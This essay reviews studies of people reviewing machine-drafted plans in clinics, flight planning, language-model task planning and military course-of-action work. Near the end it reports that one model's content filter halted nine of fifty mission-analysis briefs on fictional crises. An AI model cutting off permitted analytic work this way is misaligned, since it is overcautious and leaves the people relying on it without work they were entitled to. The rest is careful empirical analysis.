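The idea behind RADAR predates it. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, traces the word "critic" for such software to 1986. A critiquing system takes a description of a problem and the user's solution, then returns comments on that solution, whereas an expert system takes only the description and returns its own solution. Irandoust recommends critiquing systems for almost the same reasons that Vadlamudi and colleagues gave for having the commander write the plan.

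Diagnosis allows a test similar to those on planning, since a person commits to an answer and software looks for faults in it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave medical technologists four cases in which they had to identify antibodies. Those who used a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those who worked without software (*p* < 0.000005). The *p*-value makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how many errors the system prevented. Unlike in iPass, a user's answer could be marked wrong.

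A much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), tested AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult uses the language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment during a visit. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell offers advice the clinician may ignore, and a red alert opens a window the clinician must acknowledge.

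Penda first ran the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The final version runs a check whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, while the treatment is still a proposal.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used the software. After the first month, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues without it. These reductions imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits rather than 35%, and treatment errors in about 50% rather than 57%.

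This gives a rough real-world value for *c*, the share of flaws that the checker catches and fixes. If the alerts never made a good diagnosis worse, *c* would be 0.16, a third of the 0.48 in the invented example of a human draft. Some of the improvement came from better first drafts. Among clinicians who saw the alerts, the share of visits with a red alert on AI Consult's first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it barely changed among those who didn't see them. As with validation in iPass, people seem to have learned from having their errors pointed out.

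The physicians' ratings also show how much a passed check is worth:

| Last alert in the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguish better work from worse, but a third of the treatments with a green tick still contained an error. For decisions about which tests to order, the colour made no significant difference to the error rate.

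OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also saw only the written record, so if the software prompted a clinician to write more, that clinician could have received a better rating without treating the patient any differently.

### From better plans to better outcomes

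*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same software in a randomised trial that followed patients for 14 days. The trial counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. This comes close to measuring the reliability of a treatment plan.

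Clinicians seemed to plan better with the software. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with the software were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

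The trial therefore doesn't show that the software prevented failures, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller change. Recovery also depends on many things besides the clinician's decisions. The trial gives planning researchers a reason not to use expert ratings of a plan as a substitute for its results, because software may fix flaws that reviewers notice but that seldom make a plan fail.

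### Alerts that people ignore

The red alerts in AI Consult are a compromise between the two options in the RADAR survey. Clinicians must read and acknowledge a red alert, but they don't have to change anything in response.

When the study by Korom and colleagues began, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. The study can't separate the effects of the coaching and the faster software, but a correct alert clearly isn't always enough to change a clinician's plan.

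In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. However, they also judged 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians would have had to act on those too if red alerts had been compulsory.

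Some of the bad advice came from missing local knowledge. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, clinicians said that AI Consult was usually accurate but sometimes recommended medicines that are not available in Kenya, or tests that clinics like theirs seldom perform. A clinician can dismiss such a warning, but a block would delay the patient's treatment until someone overrode it.

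## Experiments that vary who drafts the plan

The clinicians in Nairobi always wrote the first draft, so those trials can't show whether correcting a draft from the software would have worked better. Testing this requires starting some people with a blank plan and others with a finished one, as an experiment with airline pilots did in the early 1990s. Two recent experiments with language models gave everyone a machine draft and varied how people could change it, so they only compare ways of reviewing a draft.

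### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each case the pilot had just taken off, found bad weather ahead and had to decide what the aircraft should do. The software displayed current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and it calculated the time and fuel for up to four routes. Ten pilots, chosen at random, used each version:

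| Version | How the pilot gets a new route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot picks each point along the route, and the software fills in altitudes, times and fuel |
| Constraints | The pilot sets limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the software finds the shortest route within them; the pilot can also sketch |
| Automatic | The software displays a route at once, one with no forecast turbulence or precipitation; the pilot can also set constraints or sketch |

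These correspond roughly to a human draft, a search within constraints the person sets, and a machine draft that the person approves. Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | took the software's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | took the more efficient northern side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
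| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | took the software's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | took the shorter northern side | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the planned route, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Almost everyone who could get a route from the software took it, and it passed fairly close to the storm. Six of the ten who sketched stayed further away (*p* < 0.004 for the difference between the groups). Sketchers also considered more options. Six of them worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Layton and colleagues considered all the chosen routes reasonable, so Case 1 shows that the drafting method changed the plan, but it doesn't show that either method produced better plans. Two sketchers left the original route later than they should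 have and used more fuel.

Case 2 showed that drawback more clearly. The storm cell to the south looked smaller, but a southern route ran into headwinds, while a northern one had tailwinds. The four sketchers who went south used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind display. Pilots in the constraints group were even less likely to open it. Only three of the ten did, but nine of the ten went north because the software's route did.

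In Case 3, the software made a bad suggestion. Storms were scattered across Texas, and when asked for the smoothest flight, the software proposed passing to the east, through a gap between two severe cells that could well grow together. It treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a gap on the forecast map as clear air. When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation, the software proposed a safer route to the west, which the researchers judged much better.

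Four pilots in the automatic group and three in the constraints group accepted the eastern route. One pilot in the sketching group chose it without any suggestion. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That ratio compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives *p* ≈ 0.30. The true share of pilots who would accept such a route could be from 12% to 74% with the automatic version and from almost none to 45% with sketching.

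The pilots in the automatic group were still better reviewers than the hypothetical ones in the failure formula, who caught a fifth of the flaws in a machine's draft. All ten pilots received a bad draft, and six rejected it. The pilots were experts and had the tools to build an alternative.

Whether pilots had asked for the software's route seems to have made little difference to how often they accepted it. The constraints and automatic groups accepted it equally often in Case 1 and differed by one pilot in Case 3. The sketchers differed from both groups. On this evidence, a fire commander who asks for a suggestion is about as likely to accept a bad one as a commander who is shown it automatically.

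The experiment can't show which version is best overall, because the researchers picked Case 3 for its bad suggestion. The answer depends on how often such cases come up in real flying. If they are rare, sketching wastes fuel on many flights to avoid danger on a few, which may still be worth it. Sketching also doesn't always avoid trouble. In Case 3, one sketcher flew east around the entire storm system and burned 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

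### Why drafting leg by leg changed what pilots noticed

Layton and colleagues recorded pilots thinking aloud and used the recordings to explain the pilots' choices in Case 1. Pilots who sketched a route had to choose it one leg at a time. Partway round the storm, they reached a navigation point where they could either turn south towards the destination or continue on a more northerly leg. They zoomed in to decide and saw that the southern leg ran close to the storm's forecast position. The sketchers chose the northerly leg after several of them wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted.

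Of the 20 pilots with a route-finding tool, 18 never faced that choice. They looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it clearly passed north of the storm, and compared its time and fuel with the original route's. Half of the automatic group did not display the airways, so they could not have seen which other legs were available.

Layton and colleagues call overreliance on the computer a shallow label for these pilots' behavior, because it gives a designer nothing to change. The label also fits Case 3 badly. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the constraints group. If pilots had simply accepted what the computer suggested, the automatic group should have explored least.

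Several of them went wrong later. They produced a western route but rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. With no other option in mind, they went back to the eastern route without considering what the storms on either side of it might do. One pilot who chose the eastern route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

This is a better explanation than "overreliance", but it doesn't show that the software's suggestion was harmless. The pilots tested their own alternative and accepted the software's route without testing it the same way, which is still relying on it too much. The explanation does suggest a remedy, which is to ask a pilot who rejects one route over a single flaw to look for the worst flaw in the other before accepting it.

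Drafting leg by leg also has a weakness, which misled the one sketcher who chose the eastern route in Case 3. At each point, this pilot took the leg that looked clearer of storms, and these locally sensible choices led him east into the gap. He never compared the complete eastern and western routes, and in the debriefing he said that west was clearly preferable. Working step by step draws attention to hazards near each step and away from the overall direction. That helped in Case 1, where the hazard lay beside one leg, but did harm in Case 3, where the outcome depended on which way round to go. A fire commander who notifies the nearest station before counting engines could make the same mistake.

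Layton and colleagues reject the idea that designers should limit automation just to keep people involved. They call it "too simplistic" because people who are involved also make bad plans.

Their explanation leaves open whether the sketchers benefited from drafting the route or only from the closer look that drafting forced on them. No group saw a machine-drafted route one leg at a time, with the alternative legs displayed at each fork. If the benefit came from the closer look, software could draft the route and then show it to the pilot this way, which would keep the fuel savings of Case 2. If it came from the drafting itself, because people think harder about choices they have to make, the same display would help less. A fire service would need to know which explanation is right to tell whether its commanders need to write plans or only read them differently.

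The researchers suggest designs close to the first option. The software could find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose, or it could warn the pilot when a route passes too near a developing storm. The researchers add that pilots might then fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The experiment tested none of these designs.

Layton and colleagues also arrived at the explanation after the fact. They had expected uncertainty about the forecast to matter in Case 3 but had not foreseen that it would affect Case 1, and they admit that they overlooked it much as the pilots did. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) attributes such failures to designers' inability to anticipate every situation. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993)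 repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who work on flight plans from the ground. They asked when computer-generated routes help or harm dispatchers' planning and how the routes change their thinking.

Case 4 had no right answer. A single storm near Dallas was drifting slowly northeast. The northern route saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but it broke the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. A third of the pilots thought the southern route's extra safety was worth the additional fuel and time. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the northern route, which the software had displayed, compared with five in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be chance. If the effect is real, a machine draft can influence a choice that depends on how much risk a person will accept, and the person may not notice that there was a choice.

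### Correcting a language model's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a different division of labour on 248 people recruited online. For every participant, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo drafted a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plan before it ran. Within each half, some could approve, correct or replace each action during execution, while the others only watched. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

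The researchers had picked three tasks with flawed drafts and three with perfect ones. They rated every plan from 1 to 5:

| Task | Flaw in the draft | Rating without editing | Rating in the two groups that could edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | both exchanges are in one step | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment | no step looks up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
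| Television repair | the last step matches no available action | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Alarms | none | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Flights | none | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan | none | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing significantly improved one plan and significantly worsened four, including all three that had a perfect rating of 5. Some of the decline was inevitable, because a perfect rating can't rise. But editing also reduced success in carrying out a plan. When the software carried out the alarm plan by itself, it succeeded for 95% of the people who couldn't edit the plan and 75% of those who could.

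The improvement was also small. Editing raised the task's success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%. The software turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, so when the plan put both exchanges in one step, the software bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and only had to split the step in two.

A reviewer with the rates from these two tasks would fix a tenth of the flawed drafts and spoil a fifth of the good ones. By the failure formula, such a reviewer helps only if more than about two thirds of the drafts are flawed. The other tasks fall between these extremes, so this is closer to a worst case than to an estimate.

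Of the 121 participants who could edit the drafts, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed. Participants who thought so may have cut details that the software needed later, but He and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The researchers also asked participants whether each plan would produce a correct result. People were right about the perfect plans 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the group and task, but right about the flawed ones only 3% to 27% of the time. Averaged over all six tasks, each group was right about half the time, as someone who trusted every draft without reading it would have been, since half of the drafts were perfect. The correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship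 and 1 a perfect one. Editing the plans took more mental effort and made people less confident in them, but it did not help people tell good plans from bad. He and colleagues think the drafts' tidy structure made the flawed ones look trustworthy.

The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the software then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so people could catch the error only during execution. Success rose from 3–6% when the software acted alone to 22–23% when people could intervene at each action, though most people still missed the mistake. This was the only task on which supervising the execution significantly improved the result. Over all six tasks, the four groups succeeded 47–56% of the time, with no significant differences between them.

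Attempts also failed when the plan was perfect. Of the 717 that began execution with a plan rated 5, 235 failed, nearly always because the software gave an action the wrong details or could not produce a valid action. With this model, a reviewer who approved only perfect plans would still see about a third of them fail.

Nobody in the study could reopen the plan once execution had begun, which made some errors harder to fix than necessary. A person who noticed halfway through that the dollar sale was missing could not add a step for it. RADAR's three-part split avoids this problem because a commander can still change anything that has not gone out as an order. One participant in the study asked for something similar, a cycle of planning, testing and returning to the plan.

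### Changing the whole plan or only a part

If people damage good plans when they edit them, it might help to confine each change to the part that needs it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) tested this with AMBIPOM, its graph-based plan editor. Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory used two versions of the editor. In the basic version, they could only edit the plan by hand or have the language model rewrite all of it. The full version also let them have part of the plan rewritten, and merge or split steps by hand or with the model's help.

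Each person answered four questions with each version, such as how far apart two basketball award winners were born. The program supplied a first plan that might contain errors, and the person had to correct any errors and find the answer. People answered 37 of 52 questions correctly with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the full one. The four-question gap is too small to show that the extra tools did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

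Participants did find editing the graph less mentally demanding with the full version (rated 3.9 against 4.4), and none named purely manual editing as their favourite method. They also made more changes with the full version, about 45 on average compared with 30, and took about as long over each question.

The plans were almost complete in both versions, scoring 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 for containing the essential steps. But as with the trip to Japan, having the right steps did not ensure the right result. About three in ten answers were wrong with the basic version and more than a third with the full one. Early in the session, participants recalculated figures and inspected intermediate results, but later, when they were tired, they accepted answers that looked plausible.

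Several participants tried to limit what the language model could alter. One compared asking for a completely new plan to "rolling a dice" and feared losing the parts that already worked. The researchers tested this fear with a separate benchmark that involved no people. They took 200 good plans, broke them in known ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, and gave the model an instruction describing each repair. Rewriting the whole plan left 97% to 100% of the other steps unchanged, depending on the type of repair. Rewriting only a part left all the other steps unchanged, as one would expect.

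The trouble with partial rewriting was that the new part often didn't work with the old ones. For the mathematics problems, the researchers ran the repaired plans and counted correct answers, leaving out the few repairs that could not be fitted back into the plan at all:

| Repair | Model rewrites the whole plan | Model sees and rewrites only the selected part | Model sees the whole plan but rewrites only the selected part |
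|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to a different software agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Partial rewriting worked well enough for rewording a step but poorly for adding one. A model given only the selected steps has no information about what the rest of the plan provides. For example, if a fire commander selected "send m1, extinguish" and asked for a repair, the model's input would not show whether a1 was already on site. Partial rewriting improved when the model was shown the whole plan, but rewriting the whole plan still worked better on the harder repairs. The comparison is a little unfair, since the instructions for whole plans identified steps by number, while those for partial changes referred only to the selected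 region. The benchmark also gave the model a correct diagnosis every time, whereas people have to find the fault before they can describe it.

To test the methods on real mistakes, the researchers asked three language models for 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 that were faulty or unreadable, GPT-4o-mini 28 and GPT-5-mini five. A stronger model then acted as the user and tried to get 51 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's faulty plans repaired. On the 26 mathematics plans, whole-plan feedback led to a correct answer 16 times and partial feedback never did. The real faults tended to be spread through the plan rather than contained in a single part.

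The falling number of faults also affects how to interpret the study by He and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5 Turbo. They deliberately gave participants a flawed draft half the time. With a newer model, a reviewer might see one flawed draft in forty, and editing as those participants did would then probably do more harm than good. Harder tasks would raise the share of flawed drafts again, so a fire service would need to measure that share on its own incidents.

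### More work without better plans

In all three experiments, people who did more work on a plan did not reliably end up with a better one. In Case 3, pilots in the automatic group compared more directions than the other groups did and chose the poor route most often. The participants who edited plans reported more mental effort and, on average, made the plans slightly worse. AMBIPOM's users made 50% more changes with the full version but answered no more questions correctly. An organisation that wants to know whether its people are really reviewing machine drafts could therefore plant known flaws in some drafts and count how many of those flaws people find. It should not judge by the number of edits they make or options they open.

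The experiments differ in what a reviewer had to know. A pilot could reject the eastern route only by knowing how summer thunderstorms over Texas behave, information the software lacked. A participant fixing the currency plan had to remember that each step triggers one action, and many of the faults in AMBIPOM's plans were steps whose inputs didn't match the outputs of earlier ones. Software finds such faults better than people do, and an automatic check like the one in iPass could have stopped the currency plan before anyone had to read it. The two recent experiments thus gave people much work that software does better, so their poor results are weak evidence about how well a fire commander who knows the steam rule would review a plan.

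The pilots' experiment is the better test of human drafting because it paired expert planners with a model that lacked information they had. Sketching reduced poor choices there, by three pilots in ten, but it also led to less efficient routes when the software's suggestion was sound.

Experience with the tools doesn't replace knowledge of the task. He et al. found that people with more experience using automatic assistants trusted the software more but were slightly worse at judging whether it had carried out a task correctly (correlation −0.195). Nearly all of AMBIPOM's users used language models heavily and said they usually verified the output, but their checking still lapsed within a session of under three hours. Layton et al. found no link between flying experience and performance, but all their pilots were very experienced, so the experiment can't show how novices would have performed.

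The stakes in each experiment were lower than in real use. The pilots did not actually fly, the money was simulated, and a wrong answer about basketball players had no consequences. Participants in the study by He and colleagues earned an extra five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People might check more carefully with passengers on board or a building on fire, though they would also have less time.

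## Military planning of courses of action

Armed forces plan with lives at stake and little time, and their staffs divided up the drafting long before they used software. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide the process into four steps. In mission analysis, the staff studies its orders, the enemy and its own forces to define the problem. It then develops several courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Next, it analyses each one, partly by wargaming, or playing the plan through against the enemy's likely moves. Finally, the commander chooses one of the plans.

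In the US Army, the commander often also supplies the candidate courses of action. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a commander who draws at least three sketches and adds to each a short statement of which unit attacks where and for what purpose. For a division of 12,000 soldiers, three or four staff officers then typically spend two to eight hours working out hundreds of tasks, with times, routes, supplies and expected losses. They record the result in a synchronization matrix, a large table with time across the top and kinds of activity, such as manoeuvre and logistics, down the side.

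Military planning differs from the fire problem because an opponent is trying to make the plan fail. A plan that passes validation may still fail at the first enemy move the staff did not expect. Staffs use wargaming to check for this, but it covers only the moves that somebody thinks of.

### Where the sketch ends and CADET begins

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, dates from around 2000 and works out the details of a plan that an officer has sketched. The officer enters the sketch as 2 to 20 tasks, including the enemy's expected ones, along with the units, the terrain and any limits on timing. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET turns these into a plan of up to 500 actions, assigning units, finding routes, scheduling the actions and estimating losses and supplies used. The officer then changes the sketch or edits the detailed plan, and usually has a satisfactory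 result within 5 to 30 minutes.

If CADET expands 20 tasks into 500 actions, people have written 4% of the plan, but they have decided where to attack and with what. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that CADET has little ability to devise a strategy and that its plans depend heavily on the sketch. In the fire problem, the equivalent sketch would be "clear the building, then put out the fire with two engines", and the software would choose the engines and add the calls to their stations.

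To allow for an enemy, CADET expands some tasks into an action, a reaction and a counteraction. For example, when one unit passes through another's lines, both are exposed to artillery. If the enemy has guns in range, CADET adds an enemy bombardment to the plan, followed by tasks to find those guns and fire back. It goes no further than the counteraction, because later moves are too uncertain to be worth planning. CADET takes the reaction from its rules without searching alternatives, so it may prepare for a move that an intelligent enemy would be unlikely to make. Kott and colleagues admit that a large part of the plan would then be wrong, although they think expert-written rules make gross errors unlikely.

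If a unit can't arrive in time, CADET generally finishes the plan and highlights the conflict rather than going back to try another way. Kott and colleagues found that officers often knew a way round such conflicts that the rules didn't include, or were willing to accept the risk. The conflicts also often pointed to a fault in the sketch, which only a person could correct. The drawback is that CADET tries essentially one way of filling in each sketch, so a sketch may have a workable completion even when CADET highlights a conflict.

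Kott and colleagues played down step-by-step mixed-initiative planning, which they considered time-consuming and poorly understood. CADET could still show its plan about ten tasks at a time so that the user could intervene along the way. Users typically worked this way only a few times, until they trusted the results, and then had CADET expand the whole plan at once. The airline pilots' experiment did not test showing people a machine-drafted route leg by leg. The behavior of CADET's users suggests that people may stop using such a display even if it improves their checking.

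### Nine officers grade the plans

To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade-sized attacks from past Army exercises, along with the matrices that the staffs had made by hand. They ran CADET on the sketches for the same attacks, and a retired officer reviewed its output, changing or deleting no more than 2–3% of the entries. The researchers then prepared each matrix in two styles, one that looked machine-made and one that looked human, including spelling mistakes. Nine officers, two of them recently retired, each graded four of the resulting 20 packages without knowing whether CADET or a staff had produced them.

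A grade of 5 out of 10 represented the typical quality of current practice. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time without loss of quality. But with about 18 gradings on each side, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 points worse for CADET to 1.2 points better, even if every grading was independent, so the test couldn't rule out a noticeable loss.

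The time saving is more convincing. Each CADET plan took about 0.4 person-hours, compared with roughly 16 for a staff. The staff figure is an estimate by people who had seen similar exercises, and CADET's figure excludes the time to enter the sketch, but neither weakness could account for a fortyfold difference.

Both sides worked from the same human sketches, so the test compared how they filled in a plan, not how they chose one. The officers also graded the plans without seeing them carried out, so their grades can't show which plans would have worked. The same limit applies to the physicians' ratings of treatment plans in Nairobi.

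The test compared people working alone with a person using software, but that person changed so little of the software's output that the test nearly measured the software by itself. A second trial, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, was a better test of people and software planning together. One team of eight officers planned by hand, and another used a set of decision aids that included CADET. The second team finished much faster with plans of comparable quality. In *AI on the Battlefield*, Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) wrote that the trial "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of command. The trial can't establish that, because only one team used each method and the teams may have differed in skill.

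Users also had difficulty understanding CADET's matrices, even though the format was familiar. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly for presenting someone else's. CADET's matrices were also unusually detailed, and their size made them harder to understand. If Kott and colleagues are right, a staff that switches from writing plans to approving them will depend more on its usual documents but find them less useful.

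### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams built planning tools in about two weeks, and military crews took part in simulated battles. Breaking Defense reported on the first experiment, and the Air Force published its own accounts of the other two, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

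| Experiment | Task | What the results compare | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | decisions by a command staff | a staff with the tools and a staff without them | decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 | choosing a weapon for each target | crews alone and crews with software, though the speeds are the software's | recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy on par with people |
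| DASH 3 | complete courses of action | software's plans and people's plans | 97% viable in under a minute for the best tool; 48% in about 19 minutes for people |

In DASH 2, the ten seconds covers the software's work but not the time a crew would need to read the recommendations and choose one. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is more than any crew could examine. Henley also reports that adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. At 70%, about 90 of the 300 solutions to each problem would be invalid, and someone would have to identify them.

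Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, was more cautious than the official account. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he recalled that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. However, he said that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

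This error looks more like a missing condition than a hallucination, the headline's term for such errors. The tool matched a weapon to a target without accounting for the weather, just as the fire model doesn't account for steam. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in every factor. Someone familiar with the sensor would catch the mistake at once, but the plan would look ordinary to anyone else.

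### What the 97% measures

DASH 3 is the strongest result so far in favour of machine drafting. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, explained the results in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of his caveats concern the human crews' score.

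The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and allowed one hour for them. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of weapons and their chances of success, but under pressure people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48% therefore comes from people working outside their expertise, and an experienced crew with a familiar problem might do much better.

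People at the winning company had also put every spreadsheet into a consistent form and translated the written guidance into something the software could use. The one-minute planning time doesn't include that work. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the guidance or the weapons changed.

The 97% is the score of the best of six companies' tools, and picking the best after seeing the results tends to overstate its reliability. If all six tools produced viable plans 90% of the time and the evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the best would score about 96% on average by luck alone. Neither account gives the number of plans or the other tools' scores, so it's impossible to tell how much luck contributed. But luck can't plausibly explain a 49-point lead over the crews.

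It is also unclear whether the winning tool would have avoided the infrared mistake. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards a plan that crews can carry out.

The crews worked with the tools, but the headline figures don't measure the plans they produced together. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. How often people improved or spoiled such drafts is unknown. If only 3% of drafts are flawed, a reviewer who fixes a fifth of the flawed ones reduces failures only if they spoil fewer than about one in 160 good drafts.

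DefenseScoop reported a further experiment in May 2026, in which the Air Force and Space Force combined several AI tools.

### Language models and mission analysis

The DASH tools started from problems that people had already defined. Mission analysis is the step that defines the problem, and a missed task or false assumption there affects everything that follows. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this step. Military planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents of orders, intelligence and guidance. The documents included some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Each model had to write a mission analysis brief of at most 3,000 words.

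The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. Most describe something the brief should contain, and the rest mistakes it should avoid. The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Across the models in the main comparison, the briefs met 58% of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that required inferring a judgement not stated in any document.

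One brief by Claude Opus 5 contained all the facts but did not connect them. It listed the weaknesses of a hostile government in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken that government.

About six in ten of the unmet requirements were outright omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. The true share of omissions may be higher, because the automatic sorting left 28% of the failures unclassified. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to notice because there is no wrong sentence to object to. The same Claude brief cited three times a paragraph that named seven partner governments, but referred only to "willing regional partners". The citations were sound, but a staff officer could not tell from the brief which embassies to call.

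The models did best at restating constraints, where they met 72% of the requirements, and worst at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding, where they met 31%. This is a problem for any division of work that leaves decisions to the commander, because a commander who doesn't know which fact a decision depends on can't ask for it.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored the mistakes to avoid separately from incorrect content, so the low rate of incorrect content doesn't mean the briefs were free of error. A typical brief contained three to five of these mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as established, and the experts had classed about two of them as critical. In the section of the brief that lists known facts, the models fell into 44% of the traps the experts had set. Such an error would put a false fact into the planner's starting state, where validation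 can't detect it.

Part of the shortfall comes from the graders cutting off each brief at 3,000 words, which shortened 23 of Muse Spark's 30 briefs. Every model for which the paper gives a figure scored higher without the limit. More reasoning made little consistent difference to scores. Claude Fable 5.1 lost points because its content filter stopped nine of its 50 briefs partway through, including all of those for one crisis. A staff that relied on that model might be left without a draft.

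The grader was also a language model, GPT-5.6, which checked each brief against the requirements without seeing the documents. It agreed only moderately well with four human planners, about as well as they agreed with one another. The planners split two against two on 26 of 190 test items.

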